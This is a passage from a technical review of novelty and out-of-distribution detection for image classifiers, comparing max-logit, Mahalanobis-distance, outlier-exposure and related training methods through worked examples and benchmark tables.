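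OOD images activated the core features of the class the network assigned them to, but less strongly than real members of that class did. They hardly activated the core features of unrelated classes. For example, iNaturalist photographs that the network labelled as plant pots activated plant-pot features and almost no rose-hip features. This is close to what the familiarity hypothesis predicts, and measuring core features locates the missing activation more precisely than measuring a norm.

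The shape of the response differed too. Known images concentrated their activation on a few core features, while OOD images spread it more evenly. Oh and colleagues built their anomaly score on this difference:

A(x) = Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

Pᵢ is the share of the image's core activation that falls on core feature i, and Qᵢ is the same share for the average member of the predicted class. Because these are shares, the score depends only on how the activation is distributed across the core features. Halving every activation leaves it unchanged.

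With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, the method accepted 41% of OOD images on average over five datasets. This was the lowest rate among the 13 methods compared, while max softmax accepted 64%. The method's AUROC was 0.873, just behind the best, 0.876. However, it accepted 82% of images from the hard novel classes in the Semantic Shift Benchmark. With a different transformer, two versions of the Mahalanobis distance accepted fewer OOD images than this method did.

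Oh and colleagues didn't visualise what the individual sparse features respond to, so it is unclear whether the OOD images lacked recognisable parts, such as the rim of a pot, and what their other active features represented. The autoencoder was also trained only on ImageNet training images, so nothing in its training would have led it to develop a feature for something those images never show.

### Rangoli and microscopy images

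Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, studied whether images of one unfamiliar concept at least produce similar activations in a network. They used two ImageNet networks and two concepts that are not ImageNet classes, microscopy images and rangoli (a South Asian art form of geometric and floral patterns). For each concept, they averaged the activations of 100 images and measured how far individual images were from that average. They scaled each image's activations to add up to 1, so overall strength again does not affect the comparison.

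Rangoli and microscopy images differed from their own averages much more than images of cats, dogs and cars did. The networks' labels were also scattered. A ResNet-50's most common label for rangoli covered only 22% of the images, and a MobileNetV2's covered only 14%. The five most common labels covered 37% to 63% of the images of each unfamiliar concept, compared with 89% to 99% for cats, dogs and cars.

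This agrees with Dietterich's remark that distances between novel images are not useful for discovering new classes. But part of the contrast may come from the choice of concepts, since rangoli designs may vary more than photographs of cats. Ponde and colleagues also merged the labels for different breeds and car types, which makes the familiar classes look more consistent. A fairer comparison would include a familiar class that varies as much as rangoli does.

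An image can also depart from the average pattern without belonging to a new class. Photographs of Turkish roads departed further from the average for Indian roads than other photographs of Indian roads did.

### Whether any detector responds to novelty itself

Dietterich and Guyer argue that the main alternatives to max logit also measure familiarity. ODIN, for example, slightly alters each image to raise its softmax confidence before scoring it, on the theory that this raises confidence more for known images. Dietterich and Guyer did not see that difference in their own experiments. Enevoldsen and colleagues tried using an image's reaction to an attack as a score. It reached an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.83 for max logit, but known and novel images with the same max logit reacted similarly. The reaction may therefore have added little to the familiarity score.

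ARPL+CS learns a reference point for what each class is not. It also generates artificial novel images near the centre of feature space and trains against them. Dietterich and Guyer interpret this training as another way to increase familiarity scores, because it pushes known images further from the centre while novel ones remain there.

They see reliance on familiarity as inherent to learning features from data without the novel classes. As a possible way around it, they suggest training a detector for any interesting image content. If the detector found an interesting region that activated fewer learned features than expected, the region might contain a novel object. This method would still rely on the absence of familiar features, but it would add evidence that something is there, and it could find the beetle beside the mayfly.

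Depending on its formula, a score can also respond to unexpected activation. In the earlier two-feature example, an average mayfly lies at (10, 0). Suppose a beetle in the same picture activates the stonefly feature and moves the image to (10, 4). The max logit is still 10, but the image is now 4 units from the mayfly mean, so a distance score could flag it. This advantage has been hard to obtain in practice. On the six-four split, Dietterich and Guyer measured an AUROC of 0.597 for the Mahalanobis distance, against 0.883 for max logit.

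## Why distance from the known classes often fails as a signal

Max logit beat the Mahalanobis distance in all five of Dietterich and Guyer's comparisons, usually by a wide margin. Both scores in each row of the table use the same network and images, so the comparisons are fair. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Known and novel classes | Max logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 known and 4 novel | 0.883 | 0.597 |
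| CIFAR-100, 10 known and 10 novel | 0.757 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette, 6 known and 4 novel | 0.814 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet, easy novel classes | 0.818 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, hard novel classes | 0.732 | 0.515 |

Garrepalli and colleagues had similar trouble with two general-purpose outlier detectors on the six-four split. An isolation forest scored 0.593. Local Outlier Factor (LOF), which divides a point's average distance to its nearest neighbours by the same average for those neighbours, scored 0.443. Max logit scored 0.776 on the same features, which is a fairer comparison than the 0.883 from a better network.

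An AUROC below 0.5 means that novel images usually look less outlying than known ones. LOF's ratio could produce this result. For example, a known image 0.3 from its neighbours, in a tight cluster where points are 0.1 apart, scores 3. A novel image 2 from its neighbours, among scattered points between the clusters that are also 2 apart, scores only 1. The data used to fit the detectors may be a simpler explanation. Garrepalli and colleagues describe fitting both detectors on their validation set, half of which was novel images. If they left those in, the detectors learned to treat them as normal.

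Yet the Mahalanobis distance can work very well, as Lee and colleagues found in 2018 when they tested CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of street numbers. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) repeated this test in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* with a WideResNet, a ResNet with more features per layer. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.969 and max logit scored 0.883 (by coincidence, the same as its score on the six-four split).

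### One useful feature among a hundred

A simple calculation shows how the same score can do so well on one task and so badly on another. Suppose a network has 100 independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1 for known images. Novel images differ only in the mean of one feature, which is 3.

Take that feature alone first, with the squared value as the anomaly score. If X is the value for a random novel image and Y the value for a random known one, the novel image scores higher when X² > Y², or equivalently when

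(X − Y)(X + Y) > 0

Both factors are normally distributed with mean 3 and variance 2, and they are independent. Each is positive with probability Φ(3/√2) = 0.983. The product is positive when the factors have the same sign, so

AUROC = 0.983² + 0.017² ≈ 0.97

Now use all 100 features. The squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of the 100 squared values. For known images it has mean 100 and variance 200. For novel images it has mean 109 and variance 236. The difference between a random novel distance and a random known one has mean 9 and variance 436, so its standard deviation is 20.9, and

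AUROC ≈ Φ(9 / 20.9) ≈ 0.67

The other 99 features add only noise, which hides most of the signal. Rescaling them doesn't help, because the Mahalanobis distance already gives every feature the same variance and therefore the same influence. In Li and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet networks, keeping only the most useful components raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points, which fits this explanation.

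Distance works better than any single feature when novel images differ slightly in every feature. If all 100 features shift by 1, any single feature gives an AUROC of only 0.64, but the squared distance adds up the small shifts and gives more than 0.999. Street-number photographs probably resemble this case, while a held-out CIFAR-10 class is more likely to differ in only a few features.

### One covariance matrix for every class

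Noise can pull an AUROC down towards 0.5 but not below it, so scores such as LOF's 0.443 need another explanation. Dietterich and Guyer point to the Mahalanobis method's use of one covariance matrix for all classes, which gives a feature the same weight for every class, whereas max logit uses the features that the classifier relies on for each class.

The two-feature insect network shows how distance can fail as a signal. Mayflies average (10, 0) and stoneflies (0, 10). Suppose mayflies have a standard deviation of 4 in the first feature, because some photographs are clearer than others, and only 0.5 in the second. Stoneflies have the reverse pattern. Averaging the two classes' variances gives a shared variance of (16 + 0.25)/2, or about 8.1, in each feature.

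A novel insect at (3, 3) then has a squared distance of (7² + 3²)/8.1 ≈ 7.1 from either mean. An unusually clear mayfly at (18, 0) has a squared distance of 8²/8.1 ≈ 7.9 from the mayfly mean, so it looks more anomalous than the novel insect. With the mayflies' own variances, the squared distances from the mayfly mean would be 39 for the novel insect and 4 for the mayfly, which is the correct order. Max logit also ranks them correctly, with a maximum of 3 for the novel insect and 18 for the mayfly.

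Estimating a separate matrix for each class takes far more data. With 512 features, each matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, and CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class.

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein found this kind of error in real networks. One was a SwinV2, a vision transformer, trained to classify ImageNet. Its feature vectors varied in length far more than they would if each class were a Gaussian cloud with the same shape. Images with longer feature vectors got larger distances, whether they were known or novel. Many novel images activate the features weakly, so their vectors were short and they were mistaken for known ones. Artificially shortening the feature vectors of novel images made detection worse, and lengthening them improved it.

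Blank images, such as a plain black square, are an extreme case because they activate few features and so have short feature vectors. The SwinV2's Mahalanobis detector failed 10 of 17 tests on simple synthetic images of this kind, where failing means accepting at least 10% of them at the threshold that accepts 95% of known images. Short feature vectors might also explain why, in Peng and colleagues' results for a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.434 on handwritten digits while max logit scored 0.998.

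The remaining cause is feature collapse, since no measure of distance can separate dogs from cats if the network gives them the same features.

### Repairs and their assumptions

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, subtract a second distance from the first:

A(x) = minₖ dₖ(z) − d₀(z)

Here dₖ and d₀ are the squared Mahalanobis distances to class k and to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training images. This relative distance removes much of the noise. Suppose the known classes have different means in only five of the 100 features. The other 95 features contribute equally to dₖ and d₀, so they cancel out. But the method relies on novelty appearing in the features that separate the known classes. If the novel images' shift of 3 is in one of the other 95 features, it cancels out too.

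Other repairs divide each feature vector by its length. Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour score does this, as does Mahalanobis++, which still uses the class means and the shared covariance matrix. In the insect example, the division moves the clear mayfly from (18, 0) to (1, 0), in the same direction as the average mayfly, and the novel insect to (0.71, 0.71), well away from both classes. The assumption is that length carries little information about novelty, which is wrong for a novel insect whose feature vector differs from a mayfly's only in being shorter.

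Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, add a term for how much an image's distances to the different classes vary:

A(x) = minₖ dₖ(z) − α · Varₖ dₖ(z)

One method uses the variance of an image's distances to the class means. It is based on the finding that a known image is usually close to one mean and far from the others, while a novel image is not clearly closest to any one mean. With six classes, distances of 1, 9, 9, 9, 9 and 9 have a variance of 8.9, and changing the 1 to 5 lowers the variance to 2.2. The method relies on the class means being evenly spaced, as they are under neural collapse. The variance is useful only as a supplement, since on its own it averaged an AUROC of 0.599 on ImageNet.

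ViM does the opposite of the relative distance. It finds the directions in which the training features vary most, measures how much of an image's feature vector lies outside them, and uses the result as the logit of an extra "novel" class. D-KNN, a successor by Peng and colleagues, computes one nearest-neighbour score inside those main directions and another outside them. It then averages the two scores after rescaling each by its usual variation on known images, so that the small differences outside the main directions count.

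These last two methods assume that novel images differ detectably from known ones in directions the classifier hardly uses. Peng and colleagues prove that D-KNN's errors vanish as the known classes collapse, but their proof assumes a fixed gap between the average scores of known and novel images, and the main doubt is whether that gap exists.

### Results on similar and dissimilar inputs

Kim and Yoon tested most of these scores on the same two ResNet-18s, one trained on all of CIFAR-10 and the other on all of CIFAR-100. For each network, the similar novel inputs come from the other CIFAR dataset. The dissimilar inputs are handwritten digits, street numbers, textures and photographs of places, and the table gives the average AUROC over these four.

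| Score | CIFAR-10 known, similar | CIFAR-10 known, dissimilar | CIFAR-100 known, similar | CIFAR-100 known, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max logit | 0.849 | 0.918 | 0.792 | 0.799 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.857 | 0.889 | 0.565 | 0.704 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.887 | 0.928 | 0.750 | 0.784 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.877 | 0.919 | 0.770 | 0.842 |
| MahaVar | 0.877 | 0.921 | 0.764 | 0.857 |
| ViM | 0.872 | 0.910 | 0.709 | 0.816 |

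Every distance score, even the plain Mahalanobis distance, beat max logit on similar inputs when the known classes were CIFAR-10, but none did when they were CIFAR-100. On dissimilar inputs, Mahalanobis++, MahaVar and ViM all beat max logit with CIFAR-100. ViM's score fell from 0.816 on dissimilar inputs to 0.709 on similar ones, as we would expect if the features of similar images have only small components outside the main directions.

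The plain Mahalanobis score of 0.857 is surprisingly high compared with Dietterich and Guyer's 0.597. The two tests use different networks, known classes and novel images, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a detail of the calculation may also contribute to the gap. Kim and Yoon add 0.001 to the variance of every feature before inverting the covariance matrix. In a direction where the known images have a variance of only 0.000001, a deviation of 0.01 would add 100 to the squared distance without this adjustment, but adds about 0.1 with it. Neural collapse can create many such directions, and Dietterich and Guyer don't mention a similar adjustment when they describe their method.

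The table leaves out a third set of similar images, from Tiny ImageNet, because Kim and Yoon used other images from that dataset to choose α and the settings of several rival methods. MahaVar beat Mahalanobis++ on Tiny ImageNet with both networks. With Tiny ImageNet excluded, MahaVar has no advantage on similar images in the CIFAR tests.

On ImageNet, the results depend heavily on the network. The next table gives Kim and Yoon's AUROCs for the hard novel classes of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. Swin-B and ViT-B are vision transformers.

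| Network | Max logit | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | MahaVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.728 | 0.473 | 0.663 | 0.687 |
| Swin-B | 0.652 | 0.746 | 0.757 | 0.773 |
| ViT-B | 0.645 | 0.714 | 0.725 | 0.731 |

The ResNet-50 result agrees with Dietterich and Guyer's for a ResNet-34. With both transformers, however, even the plain Mahalanobis distance beats max logit. MahaVar's gains are more convincing here than on CIFAR because Kim and Yoon tuned it on a different kind of novel image from those tested here. On the dissimilar iNaturalist photographs, normalising the ResNet-50's features raised the Mahalanobis AUROC from 0.642 to 0.951, above max logit's 0.912.

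Müller and Hein tested the Mahalanobis distance on 44 ImageNet networks. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, it accepted an average of 42.5% of novel images from five datasets, and normalisation cut this to 34.9%. Normalisation made detection worse for three networks, two of them transformers whose feature lengths were already well behaved. On NINCO alone, whose images are relatively similar to ImageNet's, it helped more, by an average of 10.9 points. The relative distance improved on the plain distance by about 4.6 points on NINCO but by less than 1 point over all five datasets, which fits its purpose of detecting novel inputs that resemble known ones. The largest gain Ren and colleagues reported for it, up to 15 points of AUROC, was on genetic sequences.

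Another fix adjusts the covariance matrix. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports that this raised the Mahalanobis distance's average AUROC on similar inputs from 0.688 to 0.798 with a ResNet-18. Much of that gain may come from the very weak baseline.

D-KNN's CIFAR tests include only dissimilar inputs. With WideResNets, D-KNN raised the average AUROC of the nearest-neighbour score from 0.947 to 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.915 to 0.937 on CIFAR-100. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the gain was under 0.01. On ImageNet, D-KNN raised the AUROC on NINCO from 0.861 to 0.891 but lowered it from 0.840 to 0.791 on ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen to fool classifiers.

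### Whether distance only needed a better metric

Distance may be a sound signal that the early detectors measured badly. The normalisation results largely support this view. Müller and Hein did not change the networks, so the information they recovered was already in the features. Dietterich and Guyer's results therefore show that the plain Mahalanobis distance worked poorly on their networks, but not that distance scores are poor in general.

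How the network was trained also matters. Garrepalli and colleagues tried features from a network trained with triplet loss, which rewards placing images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. LOF rose from 0.443 to 0.660 and the isolation forest from 0.593 to 0.679, but both remained below max logit's 0.776 on ordinary features. In Müller and Hein's comparison, the Mahalanobis distance accepted 49.5% of novel images as known with one ResNet-50 and 95.5% with another ResNet-50 trained differently.

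But the best metric depends on the novel class, so the defence goes too far if it assumes a single correct one. In the 100-feature example, the best metric uses only the feature that shifted, and a different novel class could shift a different feature. The relative distance and ViM rely on nearly opposite assumptions about where novel classes differ from known ones, so each can miss classes that the other would detect.

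The repaired distances also haven't been tested on the six-four split that raised the puzzle. Kim and Yoon, Müller and Hein, and Peng and colleagues all treated whole datasets as known, so their results don't show how much a better distance would narrow the gap between 0.597 and 0.883 on that split. A fair test would compute max logit and the repaired distances on the same networks, over the same draws of six known classes, with every setting chosen without using the four novel classes.

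## Training with outliers or extra classes to push novel images away

Better distance formulas leave the network unchanged, so they can't help when the encoder gives a novel image the same features as a known one. Another approach changes the training so that novel images get different features from known ones. The real novel images aren't available during training, so these methods use substitutes, such as photographs of other things or artificial examples. The methods differ mainly in what the loss trains the network to do with the substitutes.

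### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a classifier on the known images as usual and also on a large set of outliers. For an outlier, the network should give all K known classes the same probability. The loss for a known image x with label y and an outlier x′ is

L = −log p(y | x) − λ · (1/K) Σₖ log p(k | x′)

where λ sets how much the outliers count. The second term is smallest when every class has probability 1/K.

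The gradient of that term with respect to logit k is proportional to pₖ − 1/K. Training therefore lowers the logits of classes that have more than an equal share of the probability and raises the others. In the two-feature insect network, suppose an outlier lands at (6, 2), which gives probabilities of 0.98 for mayfly and 0.02 for stonefly. The loss pushes it in the direction (−1, 1) until it reaches (4, 4), where both probabilities are 0.5. The gradient is zero there, although the features are still fairly active and the largest logit is 4.

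The outcome is better when the network's weight vectors add up to zero, as weight decay tends to ensure. The logits then also add up to zero, so they can be equal only if they are all zero. With six known classes, making the logits equal therefore removes the outlier's activation in the five or so directions that affect them. The loss still doesn't control where the outlier lands in the remaining directions.

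Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned CIFAR-10 classifiers for 10 epochs with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web photographs. Averaged over several test datasets, the AUROC of max softmax rose from 0.893 to 0.978, and the false alarm rate at 95% detection fell from 35% to 9.5%. For CIFAR-100 classifiers, the AUROC rose from 0.731 to 0.879.

Artificial outliers were much less useful. When the outliers were images distorted with noise, the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, training against images from a generative network raised the AUROC from 0.881 to 0.896, and adding outlier exposure raised it to 0.972.

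### The objectosphere loss

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) observed in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* that unknown inputs often have shorter feature vectors than known ones, even after ordinary training. They designed two losses to increase this difference. The first, the entropic open-set loss, trains the network to give all classes equal probability on outliers, as outlier exposure does. They proved that a zero feature vector minimises this loss if the logits have no constant terms, but noted that other vectors may do so too. The point (4, 4) in the insect example is one of them.

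Their objectosphere loss therefore adds a penalty on the length of the feature vector:

- for a known image, max(ξ − ‖z‖, 0)²
- for an outlier, ‖z‖²

Here ξ is the minimum length that known images should have. With ξ = 15, an average mayfly at (10, 0) has a penalty of 25, which pushes it outward. The outlier at (4, 4) has a penalty of 32, which pulls it toward the origin. Max logit should then separate the two easily, because a very short feature vector can't produce a large logit.

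A more common way to use outliers is to give the classifier an extra "background" class for them. Dhamija and colleagues object that this forces all outliers into one region of feature space, whatever they look like. For example, handwritten letters used as outliers for a digit classifier would be grouped together, even though a B resembles an 8 and an O resembles a 0. The objectosphere loss lets each letter keep some of the features it shares with a digit, as long as they are weak.

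They compared these approaches on a network with only two features, so they could plot the feature space without distortion. They trained the network to classify handwritten digits, with handwritten letters as outliers, and tested it on characters from Devanagari, the script of Hindi. After ordinary training, the network gave most of the Devanagari characters a high probability of being some digit. With a background class, most fell in the background region, but many still overlapped the digits. The objectosphere loss separated them from the digits much more clearly.

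Letters and Devanagari characters are both pen strokes on a plain background, so this test doesn't show how well the method works when the outliers are less like the novel inputs. Outside image recognition, *Raman spectroscopy in open world learning settings using the Objectosphere approach* (2021) used the Objectosphere loss to identify 20 amino acids from the light they scatter, and reports 89% fewer inconclusive results than with the entropic loss.

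### Reciprocal points

Guangyao Chen and colleagues' adversarial reciprocal points method (2021) gives each known class a learned "reciprocal point", which represents what the class is not. The further an image's features are from the reciprocal point of class k, the more probable that class becomes:

p(k | x) = exp(dₖ) / Σⱼ exp(dⱼ)

where dₖ measures the separation between the features and the reciprocal point. To lower the loss on a mayfly image, training has to move it away from the mayfly reciprocal point.

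The full version, ARPL+CS, also trains the classifier against generated fakes near the centre of feature space. According to Dietterich and Guyer, both parts of the method move the known classes outward. The novel images may hardly move.

On the six-four split, Wang and colleagues found that ARPL+CS raised max logit's AUROC only slightly, from 0.925 to 0.932, while outlier exposure raised it to 0.963.

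### Synthetic outliers in feature space

Generating convincing fake images is difficult, so some methods make artificial feature vectors instead. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, mix the features of two known images from different classes:

z′ = a·zᵢ + (1 − a)·zⱼ

where a is a random number between 0 and 1. They first train the classifier until its classes approach neural collapse, when the class means are evenly spaced at the same distance m from the centre. If the two images sit exactly on their class means, the mixture's distance from the centre is

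m · √(1 − 2a(1 − a)(1 − cos θ))

where θ is the angle between the two means. With six classes, cos θ = −0.2, so a point halfway between two means is only 0.63m from the centre.

BootOOD then trains a small extra network to assign the mixtures to shells with a smaller radius than the known classes. Two further loss terms train the encoder to give mixtures the intended radius and to keep them from pointing in the same direction as any class's weights. The extra network is used only during training. At test time, the detector uses an ordinary score computed from the classifier's logits or features.

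The researchers tested BootOOD on novel images similar to the known ones. With CIFAR-10 as the known dataset, it reached an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.907 for the nearest-neighbour score on an ordinary network. With CIFAR-100, it reached 0.831, compared with 0.816 for max logit. The gains are useful for a method that needs no extra data, but they are small.

It's also unclear whether BootOOD makes novel images' feature vectors shorter. The CIFAR-10 result uses the length of the feature vector as the score. On CIFAR-100, the same score has an AUROC of 0.431, so novel images had longer vectors than known ones more often than not. Yet the paper describes a CIFAR-100 plot in which known images have clearly longer vectors, with little overlap. The 0.831 comes from a different score, the entropy of the predicted probabilities. Wang, Qin and colleagues say they chose the score for each dataset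 using only known images, but known images alone can't show which score detects novel ones best.

A more basic limit is that the mixtures fill the space between known classes, so they can teach the network only about novel images that land there. For example, no mixture of cat and truck features resembles a novel dog that lands in the middle of the cat cluster.

### Embeddings trained to separate known from unknown

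Cas-DC uses one network to separate known images from unknown ones and another to classify the known ones. *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* trains the first network, g, with a triplet loss on two known images, a and b, and an outlier u:

L = ‖g(a) − g(b)‖² − ‖g(a) − g(u)‖² + β

The loss falls as the known images move closer together and the outlier moves away, and β is the margin by which the outlier should be farther away. Unlike a classifier, this network is not trained to keep mayflies apart from stoneflies. At test time, the detector flags an image if it lies close to the average position of the training outliers.

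Cas-DC reached an AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.935 for outlier exposure, when CIFAR-10's six animal classes were known and its four vehicle classes were novel. But Cas-DC trained on half of the novel classes. The paper defines the test set as the known data plus all of the unknown data, with no mention of excluding the classes used in training. If those classes were included, the network had already learned to reject two of the four novel classes in the test.

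Its results with fewer training outliers suggest how much this matters. On Tiny-ImageNet, with 20 known and 180 novel classes, the AUROC was 0.724 when the network trained on half of the novel classes, 0.606 with 20% of them, and 0.525, barely better than guessing, with 10% (18 classes). Pushing harder by increasing β from 0.1 to 1 lowered the AUROC on street-number digits from 0.950 to 0.509.

### Training on auxiliary classes

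Dietterich and Guyer tried a simpler use of extra data, which is to train the network to recognise the extra classes too. They chose 10 CIFAR-100 classes at random as known and another 10 as novel, and used the remaining 80 as auxiliary classes. One DenseNet-100 trained on the 10 known classes, and another trained on all 90 known and auxiliary classes with the ordinary softmax loss. For both, the anomaly score used only the 10 known logits:

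A(x) = −max ℓₖ, over the 10 known classes

Auxiliary training raised the average AUROC over five random choices of classes from 0.757 to 0.886. The standard deviations were 0.033 and 0.036, so the gain is large compared with the variation between choices.

This training could help in two ways. First, it could push auxiliary images away from the known classes. For an auxiliary image, the gradient for each known logit is pₖ, which is always positive, so training lowers all ten known logits. A novel image that resembles an auxiliary class should then get lower known logits too. Second, it could improve the features of the known classes. A network trained to distinguish tigers only from chairs and clouds can rely on fur. If it is also trained to distinguish them from lions and leopards, it needs to detect stripes, which fewer novel images have.

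Dietterich and Guyer favour the second explanation, which fits their familiarity hypothesis. After auxiliary training, novel images still activated fewer features than known images did, so the network had not learned to respond strongly to novel objects. Many features had become more specialised. With ordinary training, every feature was active on at least 20% of the known images, but with auxiliary training five features were active on no more than 2%. (Some went the other way, with 20 features active on at least 70% of images.)

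The average activation also grew, from 0.34 to 0.51. Dietterich and Guyer attribute this to the softmax loss, which requires a very high logit for the correct class. The required logit rises with the number of classes. If all the other logits are 0, the correct one has to reach 6.8 to get a probability of 0.99 among 10 classes, and 9.1 among 90. Larger activations alone wouldn't improve the AUROC, though, because multiplying every logit by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged.

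The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose only from 0.540 with ordinary training to 0.588 with auxiliary training. If the extra classes had moved novel images far from the known ones, a distance score should have improved much more. This supports the idea that auxiliary training mainly makes known images easier to recognise.

That evidence isn't conclusive, because plain Mahalanobis distance can miss differences that a better distance score detects in the same features. The auxiliary network also trained on nine times as many images, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data rather than the extra labels. Outlier exposure with the same 80 classes, but without their labels, would help separate the two effects.

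### Evidence that the outliers must resemble the novel images

The main objection to all these methods is that the network may learn to reject only images like its training outliers. Wang and colleagues found signs of this when they moved from CIFAR-10 to the hard novel classes of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. They took outliers from Places (photographs of scenes) and YFCC15M (15 million varied photographs), and again used max logit.

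| Training | ImageNet | Birds | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| ARPL+CS | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Outlier exposure, Places | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Outlier exposure, YFCC15M | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Outlier exposure was slightly better than ordinary training on ImageNet with one of the outlier sources and worse in every other case. Dataset size can't fully explain these results, since the bird, car and aircraft parts have no more than 100 known classes each. Even on the older Tiny-ImageNet test, outlier exposure scored 0.802, compared with 0.813 for ordinary training and 0.848 for ARPL+CS.

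To explain this, Wang and colleagues used the networks' features to measure how far the OOD test images were from their nearest neighbours among the training outliers. AUROC fell as this distance grew. Results also got worse when they replaced the 300,000 random images used as outliers in their CIFAR-10 experiments with YFCC15M. They compared only a few sets of outliers, which may have differed in other ways, but the pattern fits the objection.

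In experiments on text, Hendrycks and colleagues found that when outliers were too different from the known data, the network could reduce the loss with easy cues that don't help it detect anything else. A bird classifier trained with outliers from Places could do the same by learning to give equal probabilities whenever there is no bird in the picture, which wouldn't help it detect a new species of bird. This might explain why outlier exposure didn't help, but not why it made detection worse than ordinary training.

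In 2025, Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with and without outliers from a dataset called TIN-597. Training with outliers, known as outlier exposure, improved detection on most of six OOD datasets, including CIFAR-100. It didn't improve detection on the handwritten digits of MNIST, probably because they look so different from photographs.

They also found that outlier exposure lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% when the test images showed the known classes in a different form, such as with blur or fog or from another image collection. A network that has learned to be uncertain about unfamiliar images may also become uncertain about unusual images of the classes it knows. An ecologist might prefer to have a blurred photograph of a mayfly set aside for inspection, but most users would want the classifier to recognise it.

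In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra class for outliers. When they tested it on the rest of CIFAR-100, it correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

### The case for outlier exposure

Hendrycks and colleagues argued in 2018 that outliers don't need to resemble the novel inputs. They trained a classifier on photographs of house numbers, with natural photographs as outliers, and tested it on a set of icons that included emojis. The false alarm rate at 95% detection fell from 11.4% to 0.3%. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, outlier exposure with photographs as outliers raised the AUROC for detecting one kind of random noise from 0.799 to 0.998.

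They consider diversity more important. A CIFAR-10 classifier improved substantially as they increased the outliers from 10 CIFAR-100 classes to 30, but adding more classes made little difference. Using CIFAR-10's ten classes as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly helped. By this standard, Li and colleagues' test with cups and skyscrapers was harsh, because two classes provide very little diversity. Diversity isn't sufficient, though, since YFCC15M is large and varied and still gave the worst results in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

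The loss of accuracy may also depend on the training recipe. Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ so that outlier exposure had a negligible effect on accuracy on ordinary test images, and added outliers only briefly at the end of training. Li and colleagues used the same weight of 0.5 but trained with outliers for all 100 epochs, with twice as many outliers as known images in each batch. The result from Hendrycks and colleagues doesn't rule out a loss of accuracy on blurred or otherwise altered images.

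The two sides have mostly tested different problems. When the known classes are all digits, as with house numbers, a network can learn to reject non-digits from almost any photographs, and emojis are then easy to reject. A new bird species is much closer to the known classes, so the network has to learn a finer distinction from the outliers. The evidence for outlier exposure is therefore strong for inputs from another dataset and weak for novel classes that closely resemble known ones.

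### Overlap between training outliers and test classes

A detector's score on novel classes is misleading if its training outliers included those classes. Dietterich and Guyer avoided this by dividing CIFAR-100 into separate known, auxiliary and novel classes. Dhamija and colleagues' letters and Devanagari characters also didn't overlap, and neither did the outlier and test classes in Li and colleagues' experiment with cups and skyscrapers. BootOOD avoids the problem because it uses no real outliers.

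Hendrycks and colleagues removed every CIFAR image from 80 Million Tiny Images before using it. This keeps the test images out of training, but other photographs of the same kinds of object could remain. These matter on the six-four split, where random web photographs may well include cats or trucks. Wang and colleagues' 0.963 is a fair measure of novelty detection only if their 300,000 random images excluded the four held-out classes.

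Even separate classes can be very similar. CIFAR-100 arranges its classes in 20 groups of five, and one group consists of bears, leopards, lions, tigers and wolves. In Dietterich and Guyer's experiment, for any given novel class, 80 of the other 99 classes were auxiliary. The chance that these included none of the other four classes in its group is about 1 in 1,000. If the leopard was novel, the network had almost certainly trained on another large predator, as either a known or an auxiliary class. A stricter test would hold out whole groups, so that the auxiliary classes include none that are closely related to the novel ones.

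## Training without outliers to keep novel images apart

Training with outliers works best when the outliers resemble the novel images, which nobody can guarantee in advance. Other methods train only on images of the known classes. Most of them give the encoder a second task, so that it has to retain more information about each image than it needs to predict the class. This extra information may distinguish novel classes from known ones.

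In the earlier insect example, the orange stripe b is 0 in every training image, so training never changes the weight on b, whether the task is classification, reconstruction or anything else. A second task can therefore only preserve properties that vary among the known insects, such as body length, which the encoder needs to describe an insect or tell it from another.

### Reconstruction in CROSR

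Yoshihashi, You and colleagues (2018) argue in *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* that the later layers of a classifier lose details that could reveal a novel object. Their method, CROSR, therefore trains a network to rebuild its input as well as classify it. The network compresses the output of several layers into codes of 32 numbers each, and a decoder uses these codes to rebuild the image. To detect novelty, CROSR joins the codes to the logits and measures how far the result is from the mean of each known class, so it can use details that never reach the last layer.

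They trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and used images from two other collections, ImageNet and LSUN (photographs of scenes), as unknowns. The table shows F1 scores averaged over four sets of unknown images. The F1 score combines errors on known and unknown images, and a perfect score is 1.

| Network | Ordinary training, logits | Reconstruction, logits | Reconstruction, logits and codes |
|---|---|---|---|
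| Plain 13-layer network | 0.667 | 0.663 | 0.731 |
| DenseNet | 0.703 | 0.732 | 0.735 |

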